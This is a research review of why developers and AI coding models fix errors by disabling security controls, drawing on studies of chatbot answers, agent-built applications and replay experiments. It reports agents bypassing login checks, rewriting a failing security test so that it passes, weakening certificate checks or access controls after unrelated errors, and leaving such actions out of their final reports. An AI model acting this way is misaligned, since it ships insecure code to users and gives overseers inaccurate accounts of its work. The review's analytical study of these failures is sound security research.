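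They gave each question to all three models and read the 900 answers to see which ones warned about the vulnerability.

| Questions | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user had raised security | 42 of 150 (28%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Nobody had, and the code was rewritten | 19 of 150 (13%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, although Claude 3's 18 of 150 is slightly lower.

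Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first group because they had seen those discussions in training. That may be right, but the groups also differ in other ways. A flaw that a passing reader noticed is probably easier to spot than one nobody mentioned, and code full of dummy variable names is harder to follow.

The percentages don't show whether models warn less often than people do, because the researchers chose the questions according to whether a person had raised security. That fixed the human rate at 100% in one group and 0% in the other. All the code was also vulnerable, so a model that attached a security warning to every answer would have got a perfect score, even though developers would probably stop reading that many warnings.

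The paper's rates cover many kinds of vulnerability, with no separate rate for disabled certificate checks. Across the three models, 31% of answers warned about code that wrote secrets to a log, 30% about passwords in the code, and only 14% about debugging features left on. The debugging features are perhaps the most like `verify=False`, since a developer may have chosen either setting on purpose while testing.

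Even when a model gives a warning, the developer may ignore it. In a preliminary study, Sajadi and colleagues searched 3,794 conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared publicly by October 2023. They found 102 technical conversations that mentioned security, and ChatGPT had brought it up first in 69. The developer took up the subject in 14 of those 69. Many of the warnings were vague reminders to keep security in mind, and only 24 of the 69 included details about how to write the code.

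All three models in the main experiment came out by spring 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. The percentages describe those models and shouldn't be used as estimates for current ones.

### Asking for security

Sajadi and colleagues then took 50 questions, 25 from each group, on which none of the models had given a warning, and tried them again on GPT-4 with extra instructions.

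| Added to the question | Warned, where a user had raised security | Warned, where nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| CodeQL's description of each vulnerability | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The results suggest two reasons for the missing warnings. With the short instruction, GPT-4 identified the problem in 19 of the 25 questions from the first group, so in most of those cases it could find the flaw but hadn't mentioned it until prompted. In the rewritten questions, it usually couldn't identify the flaw without CodeQL. A more capable model should be better at finding flaws, but it might still answer only the question the developer asked.

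The short instruction is easy to add, but someone who has forgotten about `verify=False` has no particular reason to add it. The researchers built a prototype tool that adds CodeQL's findings automatically. In 4 of the 50 answers, however, the extra information led GPT-4 to address the vulnerability without answering the programmer's question.

A general request for security also had mixed results in *You still have to study* (Götz, 2024), which tested ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, CodeWhisperer and CodeLlama. Each assistant wrote a small application for private notes, once in Python and once in JavaScript. None of the eight applications had CSRF protection at first. When Götz asked for secure code without saying what was wrong, only ChatGPT's Python version gained effective protection. The other seven needed specific hints, and three of those needed full instructions.

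In JavaScript, all four assistants chose `csurf` at least once, a package its developers had abandoned in 2022 because of security flaws. A developer who checked only that the application had a CSRF package would have missed the problem.

### People and models on the same tasks

The most recent comparison, Rashidi's *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (July 2026), uses newer models. It compares 117 pieces of code from Stack Overflow answers with 411 from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The code covers 31 tasks, such as setting up CORS or checking a login token. A program searched each piece for text patterns associated with secure or insecure code.

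These are the results for the controls discussed so far, with the percentages converted back into numbers of samples:

| Pattern in the code | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off CSRF protection in Spring | 1 of 8 (12%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Allows every origin with a wildcard | 6 of 24 (25%) | 13 of 41 (32%) |
| Lists specific origins | 7 of 24 (29%) | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Verifies a login token's signature | 13 of 20 (65%) | 41 of 43 (95%) |

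The CSRF result is based on a single Stack Overflow answer that turned off the protection. If one of the 20 samples were picked at random, it would be a Stack Overflow answer 40% of the time. In addition, according to the paper's text, some models disabled Spring's protection, but its tables show none that did.

The wildcard result is nearly as weak. The paper describes the wildcard as more common in human answers, but this is true only in Python, where it appeared in 4 of 8 human samples and 2 of 15 model samples. Models used it more often in JavaScript, in Go and overall.

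The differences for specific origins and token signatures are larger and less likely to be due to chance. But the model samples averaged 50 lines and the Stack Overflow samples 14, and a longer program has more places for any pattern to appear, whether secure or insecure. Many Stack Overflow answers are fragments that assume the reader has the rest of the program, so a check missing from the fragment may exist elsewhere.

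Sorting code by text patterns can also misclassify it. The 41 model samples produced 42 matches across the wildcard and specific-origin categories, so at least one sample matched both. That could happen if a program used the wildcard and a comment gave a specific site as an example. The patterns can also miss code that allows every origin. The Python line `CORS(app)` does this through the Flask-CORS library, but it contains no asterisk. At least 11 of the 24 Stack Overflow samples matched neither pattern, and some of them may also have allowed every origin.

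All the model samples came from requests for new code, with no failing program to repair, so a wildcard in an answer shows what the model writes by default. The model could well behave differently when a developer pastes in a CORS error and asks how to get rid of it.

A smaller experiment in the paper did involve repairs, but it started from insecure code instead of an error. Rashidi gave seven models 21 short vulnerable programs and asked them to fix the security problem. A repair counted as successful if it replaced the insecure pattern with a suitable secure one. The models succeeded in 77% of 131 attempts. All seven replaced a CORS wildcard, and five restored a missing signature check on a login token.

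These models usually gave the correct fix when the request called the problem a security issue. But a developer with a CORS error normally describes it as a page that won't load its data.

### "Restrict this in production"

One of the models in the comparison, north-mini-code, answered the request for a CORS configuration with a small Flask application. Flask is a Python web framework. The relevant lines were:

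```
# For production, restrict 'origins' to specific domains
CORS(app, resources={r"/*": {"origins": "*"}})
```

Two other examples in the paper follow the same approach. One program fetches any web address a user supplies, with a note to check the addresses in production. The other verifies login tokens using the secret `your-secret-key`, with a comment about using environment variables instead.

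The paper doesn't count how many samples had such comments. They are probably not rare, since three appear among the few model answers it prints, though Rashidi may have chosen those answers because they were interesting.

The wildcard is partly defensible. If the developer hasn't said which site needs access, the model can't list it, and a made-up address would cause a CORS error. The comment is more useful than a warning in the text around a Stack Overflow answer, because it stays with the code when somebody copies it. But the program runs equally well if nobody reads the comment. Deng and colleagues found the same problem in the login route, where a note about adding a password check had no effect.

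The model could instead have made the missing information impossible to overlook:

```
CORS(app, origins=os.environ["ALLOWED_ORIGINS"].split(","))
```

This version reads the permitted sites from an environment variable and stops with an error at startup if nobody has set it. The developer can use `http://localhost:3000` on a laptop and the real address on the public server without editing the code. (Someone could still set the variable to `*`, but they would have to do it deliberately.)

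Morkonda and colleagues gave seven AI tools 81 requests each for Python code and looked for vulnerabilities in the 567 results. The most common vulnerability was exposure of private information, with 381 cases. In 69% of these, the code turned on Flask's debug mode, which helps programmers find mistakes but can let an outsider run commands if it stays on in a public application.

The use of debug mode shows how often a setting meant for development can end up in code that a developer might deploy. It doesn't count as disabling a security control to remove an error, because no check had blocked anything. The paper recommends adding security warnings to generated code as comments, but it doesn't report how many of the programs included a comment warning about debug mode.

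None of CodeWhisperer's programs turned debug mode on. Morkonda and colleagues think Amazon, which makes the tool, probably designed it to avoid the setting. If so, a company can prevent at least some of these mistakes even when developers don't ask for secure code. The other tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the high count again comes from older models.

### Where a model could have learned it

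Public code contains many examples of `verify=False`. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected about a million Python files from popular GitHub projects for experiments on attacks against code-writing models. In one part of the collection, 427 of the 4,019 files that used `requests.get`, the usual command for fetching a page with Requests, contained `verify=False`. In a second part, 471 of 4,124 did, for a combined rate of 11%.

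A model trained on code like this would have seen the setting many times, even without Stack Overflow answers or an attacker's interference. The projects had at least 100 GitHub stars, so the examples didn't come only from abandoned experiments. But like other counts of finished code, this count doesn't show how many of the settings were first added to fix an error.

A language model predicts text from the text before it, so how often it writes `verify=False` depends on the request and can't be inferred from the setting's 11% frequency in finished files. A request for a script to download a public web page gives the model little reason to mention certificates, but a pasted certificate error makes the setting much more relevant. Published files usually don't include the error message that led to the change. Forum threads keep the error and the answer together, so they are a more likely source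 of the association between the two.

Later training also changes the frequencies, because companies reward models for answers that people prefer or for code that passes tests. In the July 2026 comparison, all 41 model samples for storing passwords used a method designed for that purpose, compared with one of six older samples from Stack Overflow. Later training or newer examples in the training data could explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two.

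### Starting from the error message

None of these studies gave a current model an error message alone and counted how often it proposed a disabling fix. Götz describes the closest case. CodeLlama had written code to encrypt notes with the user's password, and the encryption library evidently rejected the password because it was the wrong length for a key. CodeLlama's next version padded or cut passwords to 16 characters, which should have removed the error but made the keys easy to guess.

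The new code left the library's length check on, so it didn't strictly disable a security control. It passed the check with a key that lacked the randomness a good key needs. After Götz asked for a secure way to create the key, CodeLlama used a suitable method. One incident with an old model can't show how common such answers are.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model the download script with its `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` message, ask for a fix, and repeat this for CORS, CSRF, permission and login errors. Searching the answers for `verify=False` would not be enough, because a good answer might mention the setting to advise against it. They would learn more by recording whether the disabling fix comes first, whether the answer includes a proper repair, and whether it explains what the developer would lose.

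The experiment should also vary how much information the model receives. The error message alone doesn't distinguish a company proxy from an attacker, so the best answer may be a command that shows who issued the certificate. A developer has to run that command and report the result, while a coding agent can run it itself.

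## What coding agents do when they debug an application

A coding agent can run the diagnostic command itself. Given the download script and its certificate error, it can look up who issued the certificate, work out that a company proxy is re-signing the traffic, and set the script to trust the proxy's root certificate. It can also add `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking, then run the script again and see that the report downloads.

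Agents generally debug in a loop:

1. Run the program or its tests.
2. Read the output, including any error message.
3. Pick a likely cause and edit the files.
4. Run the same command again.
5. Go back to step 2 if the command failed, and stop if it succeeded.

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the commands and returns the output to the model. It also supplies the agent's tools and instructions and can add its own checks.

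Disabling a security control can end this loop early, because the command in step 4 normally makes only a legitimate request, which succeeds without the control. The agent may also be unable to make the proper repair. It usually can't ask the IT department for a root certificate, install a missing certificate on someone else's server or change the CORS headers of another company's API. In those cases it should stop and tell the user what is needed, but the error remains.

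When an agent debugs an application, the user may see only the agent's final message and a working page, whereas someone who debugs by hand at least sees the line they add. On a team, a colleague may read the change before deployment, but a person building an application alone may never open the files.

### Applications built almost entirely by agents

Deng and colleagues drew the 200 applications for their audit from a collection of 9,041 built with Claude Code or Lovable. To assemble the collection, they searched GitHub for traces these tools leave, such as a directory named `.claude`, and found 74,800 projects. They dropped projects that were very small, very large or poorly documented. They then kept only those in which an agent had made the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code.

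The median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and its first and last commits were about eight days apart. Deng and colleagues infer that people probably didn't review the code carefully. This seems reasonable, although a commit history doesn't record who read the code.

The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that the public could reach. Two coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited all 200 and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live site, and passed 1,287 on to two of the researchers. They kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one of these vulnerabilities.

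Two researchers labelled the causes separately, describing in their own words how each vulnerability had arisen. Their labels agreed well, and they merged them into eight causes:

| Cause | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | Nobody stated a requirement that the code had to meet | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent built in an unsafe placeholder to get a demonstration working | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
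| Incomplete change propagation | The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent removed an error by weakening or bypassing a control | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a step to the user, who didn't take it | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent put off a security task and never returned to it | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
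| Hallucination | The agent relied on a function or fact that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) | 62% (by subtraction) |
| Insecure instructions | The project's instructions asked for an unsafe design | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

The 8.4% is a share of the vulnerabilities found. It doesn't show how often agents respond to a security error by turning off the control, because nobody counted the errors that agents repaired properly. It also isn't a share of applications, since one application can contain several disabled controls.

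Some of the 174 demonstration shortcuts could have begun as disabling fixes and so belong in a different row. A fixed password, for example, might be a placeholder the agent planned from the start or a response to a failed login, and the saved code can look the same either way. If the error appeared only in the conversation between the user and the agent, the commit history may not show that it came first.

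The Supabase bypass route described earlier is a clearer case, since the agent added it in response to a login error. The researchers treat it as a critical vulnerability. The agent could get rid of the error by sending users around the failing check, without deleting it. A reviewer looking for a deleted check or a setting such as `verify=False` could easily miss this kind of fix.

### Replaying the mistakes

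Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat the same mistakes. They chose 70 vulnerabilities from seven of the eight causes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the vulnerability appeared and asked an agent for the originally requested functionality, without mentioning the security requirement. They then checked by hand whether the same vulnerability, or a similar one, had returned.

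The baseline runs used an ordinary harness, OpenAI's mid-range model GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each differed from the baseline in one way. Three repeats of every combination gave 1,680 runs, and the vulnerability returned in 434 of them (25.8%).

Nine of the 70 targets were function-fix side effects, which gives 27 runs for each configuration:

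| Configuration | Function-fix flaw returned | Flaw returned, all seven causes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 of 27 (48%) | 54 of 210 (26%) |
| Harness with added security instructions | 7 of 27 (26%) | 25 of 210 (12%) |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 7 of 27 (26%) | 23 of 210 (11%) |
| Request for well-structured code | 9 of 27 (33%) | 48 of 210 (23%) |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 27 (37%) | 55 of 210 (26%) |
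| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 of 27 (41%) | 83 of 210 (40%) |
| Request to review its own changes | 11 of 27 (41%) | 50 of 210 (24%) |
| Detailed technical request | 15 of 27 (56%) | 96 of 210 (46%) |

In the baseline runs, function-fix flaws came back more often than flaws from any other cause. Demo-oriented design was next, at 31%.

The researchers chose these nine targets because an agent had already made the mistake there, so the 48% isn't an estimate of how often agents turn off a security control that blocks them. Many ordinary login and CORS errors probably have an obvious proper fix, so the rate across them could be much lower.

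Nine targets is also a very small sample, and running each one three times provides less evidence than 27 separate targets would, because all three repeats gave the same result in 78% of the combinations of target and configuration across the whole experiment. The 13 baseline failures could therefore come from as few as five targets, and the drop to seven failures with the hardened harness could come from two targets on which the agent changed its approach. Even if all the runs were independent and the harness made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

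Across all 70 targets, the hardened harness and the production-ready request each cut failures by more than half, which is stronger evidence than the nine function-fix targets provide alone. The results on those nine point in the same direction, so both changes probably also reduce fixes that disable security controls, but nine targets are too few to show by how much. Terra did much better than Luna overall, but function-fix failures showed no trend with model strength, with 11 for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 10 for the strongest.

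The researchers counted only whether the vulnerability returned, so a run in which the agent left the program broken would count as safe. The 14 baseline runs without the flaw may therefore not all have been proper repairs.

Still, the experiment shows that the original mistakes weren't just quirks of one agent. Claude Code and Lovable built the applications, and a model from another company often made the same choice from the same starting point.

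Companies have released newer models since then, but two searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no similar measurement for any model released since August 2026. The searches didn't cover system cards, the reports developers publish about their own models, so one may exist there.

### Shipping a risk the agent has mentioned

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability returned, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk. Deng and colleagues found that it often added a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem. The count of 90 covers all seven causes, and the researchers don't give a separate count for function-fix side effects.

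In about a fifth of the failures, the agent mentioned the risk but ignored it. This doesn't show how often agents ignore the risks they mention, because the researchers looked for these remarks only in failed runs. In other runs, an agent may have mentioned the same risk and then avoided it. The remaining 344 failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the problem or may have noticed it without writing anything about it.

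*The Memory Trap* (2026), a paper on how agents use notes from earlier tasks, gives an example of a risk that was recognized but not prevented. Claude Opus 4.7 was working on a program whose permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, although according to the program's documentation they should have had none. A test correctly failed, and the agent couldn't edit the faulty file because it belonged to another user.

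Without any notes, the agent tried to make the file writable, but the system blocked the change. The agent then left the test alone and explained that changing it would hide a security problem. In the other condition, the agent had a note to fix the test and not the code, drawn from ten earlier repairs in which the tests really had been out of date. With this note, the agent rewrote the test to expect that an unknown user could delete things, and the test passed. The agent's closing message still described the fault as a real security bug.

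The agent rewrote the test in both runs with the note and in neither run without it. Four runs of a scenario built to show the effect can't establish how common it is. The control was broken from the start, so the agent didn't disable it. But the loop ended the same way, with a passing test and a program that gave strangers an administrator's powers.

### Loosening security after an unrelated error

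The audited applications don't show everything the agents tried while working on them. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) recorded every step that agents took after a harmless error. They gave the agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or downloading one from a website, and simulated a single fault, such as a missing page or a refused permission. A language model then searched the records for unsafe behaviour, and the researchers checked samples of its output.

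Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Most of the categories, such as searching through unrelated files or emailing strangers, have little to do with disabling a control. Two are closer. One is weakening transport security, the protection of data on its way across the network, and the other is changing access controls. These are the counts for four harnesses, all running the model GPT-5:

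| Simulated error | Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page missing (120 runs each) | Weakened transport security | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Too many requests (18 runs each) | Weakened transport security | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Permission denied (18 runs each) | Changed access controls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| File needs administrator rights (18 runs each) | Changed access controls | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

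The first two errors were unrelated to transport security. Skipping the certificate check doesn't make a missing page available. These changes could remove the protection but not the error, so they weren't disabling fixes. Perhaps the agents were trying many variations of a command, and some happened to skip the check.

The test set-up is another possible explanation. Jha and colleagues produced the fake web errors with an intercepting proxy, so an agent whose tools didn't trust the proxy would also have met certificate errors. However, the runs without a simulated error probably used the same proxy, and across 406 successful ones the researchers found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

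The model was the same in every column, so the large differences come from the harnesses. Magentic-One changed access controls in 7 of its 18 permission-denied runs, while Codex and Claw Code never did. A rate measured with one harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves in another. The counts include some behaviours that an agent only planned, or tried and failed to carry out.

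Among the OpenAI models tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, more capable models weakened transport security more often. Jha and colleagues are cautious about this trend because they had far fewer runs of the other models than of GPT-5.

In their final reports, agents left out 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they had successfully carried out. A user who reads only the final report could easily miss a weakened setting, even when the agent has given up on the original task.

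### A loop that includes a security scanner

In the usual debugging loop, loosening a security control produces no new error. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied a loop that could flag a loosened control as an error. The models wrote AWS configuration files, which describe servers, storage and permissions. After each version, one program checked the syntax and a scanner called Checkov checked the security settings. The model received the errors from both and tried again, up to five times.

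The researchers looked for security checks that a configuration passed before a repair and failed afterwards. This happened in 13.8% of 5,968 task attempts by a loose count and 3.3% by a strict one. The counts differ because a configuration may contain several storage areas, and the scanner checks each one. The loose count can include a repair that made nothing worse if one of the areas had been failing all along. The strict count includes only repairs where every area passed before and failed after, so it misses damage to just one of several areas. The true rate is probably between the two.

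In most cases the model had reorganized the file and lost a security setting in the process. Simple deletion of security settings accounted for only 3.6% of the repairs that made something worse by the loose count, or 8.2% by the strict one. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers classified any large change to the file's structure as a reorganization, even if the model had also deleted a setting.

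By the loose count, 36.6% of the lost checks passed again later, usually after the next repair. The scanner's report probably helped, since it turned a lost setting into an error the model had to deal with. But these results are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when a security control blocks its request. No control blocked the models while they worked, they were told from the start to use secure settings, and both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are old.

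### Changes submitted for review

Agents also contribute to established projects by submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers can accept or reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to pick out 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects before August 2025. They then ran the scanner Semgrep on the projects before and after each change.

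The scanner raised new alerts for 104 of the 675 requests (15.4%), but few of the alerts involved disabled controls. Of the 853 alerts, 306 concerned inefficient text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to slow a program down. Another 110 concerned code that might let an attacker run system commands, and 87 concerned access to files outside the intended directory. At least five concerned faulty certificate checks, all in requests from the agent Cursor that the maintainers hadn't yet accepted or rejected.

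A few pull requests can account for most of the alerts in such totals, since one alone produced 109. Also, not every alert is an exploitable vulnerability.

These results are compatible with the audit of agent-built applications because Rabbi and colleagues studied different work. In many of their pull requests, the agent was already trying to improve security. Their keywords included "CSRF" and "bypass" but not "CORS", "certificate", "permission" or "login". A pull request called "Fix CORS error on the invoice page" would probably not have been in the sample, yet that kind of change is the most likely to disable a security control. A scanner with general rules would also have trouble recognizing an extra login route, which looks much like any other route.

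Review didn't filter out the flagged changes. The percentages Rabbi and colleagues give for each agent imply that 51 of the 354 accepted pull requests (14%) had new alerts, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Maintainers may have judged some of the alerts harmless, but they mostly rejected pull requests for reasons other than the alerts, or without giving a reason.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 pull requests in the same collection as related to security. Maintainers took longer over these than over other agent pull requests and accepted them less often. The extra time suggests more caution, although it may include time the pull requests spent waiting to be read.

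In some systems, another agent reviews the code. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks and examined 1,030 results. They confirmed that 170 passed the available functional checks but were insecure, including 52 in which the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. In one case, the planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could request, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking only that it was complete.

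All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so reviewing agents that use newer models may well do better. The researchers also studied only the insecure code that got through, so we can't tell from their work how often a reviewing agent had caught a problem earlier.

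## Why people and models choose the same fix

Programmers were turning off certificate checks long before language models could write code, and coding agents now do much the same thing. There are at least six possible reasons, and several could be true at once. Researchers can test each one by checking its predictions, which often differ for people and models.

| Proposed cause | Prediction for people | Prediction for models |
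|---|---|---|
| A working program is visible and lost protection isn't | They stop once the program runs, even if they care about security | Training or debugging that checks only function will favour disabling fixes |
| The error identifies the control, not the fault | Better messages reduce disabling fixes | A model makes more proper repairs when the error comes with a diagnosis |
| Turning the control off takes one line, while the repair needs facts | Disabling fixes are rarer when the repair is easy to work out | The length of the code matters little, but access to the facts matters |
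| The helper can't see the environment | Strangers give worse advice than people with access to the system | Agents do better than chatbots |
| Nobody undoes a temporary change | Even developers who understand the risk ship the change | Agents leave a note and never return to it |
| The helper doesn't know the risk | Telling them is enough | A model that recognizes the risk avoids it |

### Visible success and invisible loss

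A small calculation shows how the difference in visibility affects the choice. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a working program is worth 1 to the developer. Turning off the control always gets it working and costs 0.02 in effort. A proper repair costs 0.2 and works 60% of the time. There is a 10% chance that somebody later notices the disabling fix, in which case the developer pays a penalty, P. The expected values are:

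```
Disabling fix:  1 - 0.02 - 0.1 × P  =  0.98 - 0.1 × P
Proper repair:  0.6 × 1 - 0.2       =  0.4
```

The repair is the better choice only if P is more than 5.8, nearly six times what the working program is worth. The penalty needed depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Chance that somebody notices | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |
| 1% | 58 |
| 5% | 11.6 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
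| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0.58 |

Making the repair easier also helps. If it took 0.05 units of effort and worked 95% of the time, a penalty of 0.8 would be enough at the original 10% detection rate.

Developers can also try the repair first and turn off the control if it fails. With the original numbers, this is the best plan for any penalty between about 3.1 and 9.8. Even with a fairly high penalty, some developers would therefore still turn off the control after a failed repair. The calculation also assumes that the developer bears the penalty, but an attack mostly harms the program's users.

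Developers sometimes check whether their app is still protected, but use a test that can't show the fault. For *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013) interviewed 14 developers whose Android or iPhone apps had faulty certificate checks. After the researchers explained the danger, one developer inspected the app's traffic with Wireshark, a tool for reading network data, and saw that it was encrypted. "So I really cannot see what the problem is here", the developer concluded. To find the fault, the developer would have had to present the app with a false certificate.

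*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) describes a similar problem in a popular piece of code for a small file server. An outsider can read files outside the public folder by putting `../` in the address. Browsers and `curl` normally remove the `../` before sending the request, so the attack fails when a developer tries it in a browser. The researchers think this may be one reason developers believe the code is safe. The code lacks a check rather than disabling one, but the missing protection is just as hard to notice.

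### Messages, switches and missing facts

The best evidence that poor error messages cause fixes that disable security controls comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which improved logs prevented nearly all the insecure fixes. That result applies to people dealing with access problems. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on models, giving them the same error with and without a diagnosis.

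Turning off a control can take very little code, but that can't fully explain the choice. curl's library checks certificates against trusted authorities by default, and an application can stop this by setting one option to `FALSE`, as curl's lead developer explains in *disabling cert checks*. Spring's repair for a JavaScript front end could also be very short, yet most of the applications that Islam and colleagues studied had turned CSRF protection off. To use the repair, a developer has to know that it exists and that it suits the application.

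Fahl and colleagues found that this knowledge was scarce. Stack Overflow threads about accepting all certificates had more than 30,000 views, while searches for "pinning", which limits an app to certificates its developer has chosen, returned only three threads, with fewer than 600 views in total. Yet 7 of the 10 interviewed developers who accepted the researchers' help chose pinning. The developers said they wouldn't have known how to do it alone.

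Georgiev and colleagues blame badly designed programming interfaces with a confusing array of settings. That explains PayPal's mistake with curl, where the programmer was trying to turn the check on, but it explains `verify=False` less well because its name makes its effect fairly clear. Still, a system's design can make the repair harder than necessary. One developer told Fahl and colleagues that some users wanted to connect to blogs with self-signed certificates. Android had no easy way to warn those users, so the app accepted such certificates for everyone.

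Helpers who can't inspect the server have another reason to suggest disabling a security control. Suppose a certificate error has five equally likely causes, each with its own repair. A forum user or chatbot with one chance to help will pick the right repair a fifth of the time, whereas turning off verification removes the error in all five cases.

If models choose the disabling fix because they can't see the machine, agents should choose it less often than chatbots, since agents can inspect the machine. No study has compared the two on the same security errors. But the agent that wrote the Supabase bypass route could presumably read the project's code, so the mistake can probably happen without poor visibility.

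### Temporary changes

Five of the 14 developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed had turned off verification because their test servers used self-signed certificates. Some wrote code to accept every certificate, while others copied it from forums. They then forgot to remove it before releasing their apps.

When the researchers pointed this out, three of the five recognized a serious threat. The risk grew when they released the app, but the program produced no new error that would make them reconsider.

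Agents have a similar problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that as a project grows, a note such as "add password verification here" can drop out of the text the agent is working with, and the agent has no external reminder. In their replay experiment, flaws of this kind returned in 6 of 21 baseline runs and 6 of 21 runs with added security instructions. General security advice may do little to remind an agent of one unfinished task, although these runs covered only seven flaws.

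Forgetting explains only some of the cases. Other developers in the interviews meant the change to be permanent. One wanted to avoid paying for a certificate, and another had a client whose certificate authority wasn't in Android's trust store.

### Knowing the risk

Many of the developers simply didn't understand what they had removed. One team that usually built server software told Fahl and colleagues that "we just implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet". Only one of the 14 thought that insecure connections shouldn't be taken too seriously, so most don't seem to have been indifferent to security. (This may flatter developers in general, since the researchers had contacted 78 and only 14 agreed to an interview.)

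Ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The researchers told all 78 developers about the danger and recommended a quick fix, but three months later 51 hadn't fixed their apps. Another 21 had, and six apps were no longer available. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers had made the fix, compared with 12 of the other 64. Direct help may explain some of this difference, but developers who agreed to talk were probably also keener to fix the problem.

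Some developers tried to fix the problem and got it wrong. The company behind a banking app needed two attempts even though the researchers had sent it the necessary code. Another developer added a host-name check but still accepted all self-signed certificates, which made the check useless.

Like people, models sometimes produce a flaw they have recognized. This happened in about a fifth of Deng and colleagues' failed replay runs. Knowing the risk probably helps, but it isn't enough to keep people or models from making the mistake.

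### An expert who asked first

In 2006, Kurt Roeckx, an experienced maintainer of the OpenSSL package in Debian, a version of Linux, accidentally removed a security protection after asking other experts for advice. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts that a user had run OpenSSL with valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. Valgrind warned that OpenSSL's random number generator was using memory the program had not filled.

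Roeckx traced the warnings to two lines. He wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list that he was thinking of removing both, but had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. He got few replies and no objections. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

He removed both lines, and the warnings stopped. Removing one line was harmless, but removing the other weakened the generator so much that outsiders could easily predict the cryptographic keys made with it. The fault, now known as CVE-2008-0166, went unnoticed for up to two years in Debian and in systems based on it, such as Ubuntu.

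The two lines contained the same code. In *Bug#363516*, Hudson (2008) complained that people discussing the change had overlooked its context. According to a comment on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), one copy mixed leftover memory into the generator, which wasn't essential. The other was in the function that adds fresh randomness, and that function did nothing without it. The commenter also says the original bug report covered only the first copy.

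The change removed a protection along with valgrind's warning, and the weakened program appeared to work because the new keys still encrypted data and logged people in. It wasn't strictly a disabling fix, since a random number generator doesn't refuse requests and valgrind isn't a security control.

Roeckx knew that he didn't understand the effect, so he would have learned little from a reminder about security. The people he asked had seen only a short description, not a finished change. The reply about debugging may have referred to a test version, as a member of the OpenSSL team later argued. Edge thinks Roeckx should have sent the team an actual patch, which would probably have received more attention and been rejected.

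Commenters on Edge's article pointed out that OpenSSL already had a safer fix, the build option `-DPURIFY`, which left out only the harmless line.

### Three ways training could teach the habit

A language model could learn to fix errors by disabling security controls from its training text, from users who prefer answers that seem to work, or from tests that reward working code. All three would produce similar answers, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing one part of the training and leaving the rest alone.

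Imitation is the best-supported explanation. Akhoundali and colleagues traced the unsafe file server back to about 2010 and found it on several well-known sites for programmers and in 1,756 vulnerable GitHub projects. When they asked popular chatbots for a similar server, the code was vulnerable in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when they asked for a secure version. These results fit imitation, but the experiment didn't vary the models' training data, so the models might also write this code because it is the simplest way to do the job.

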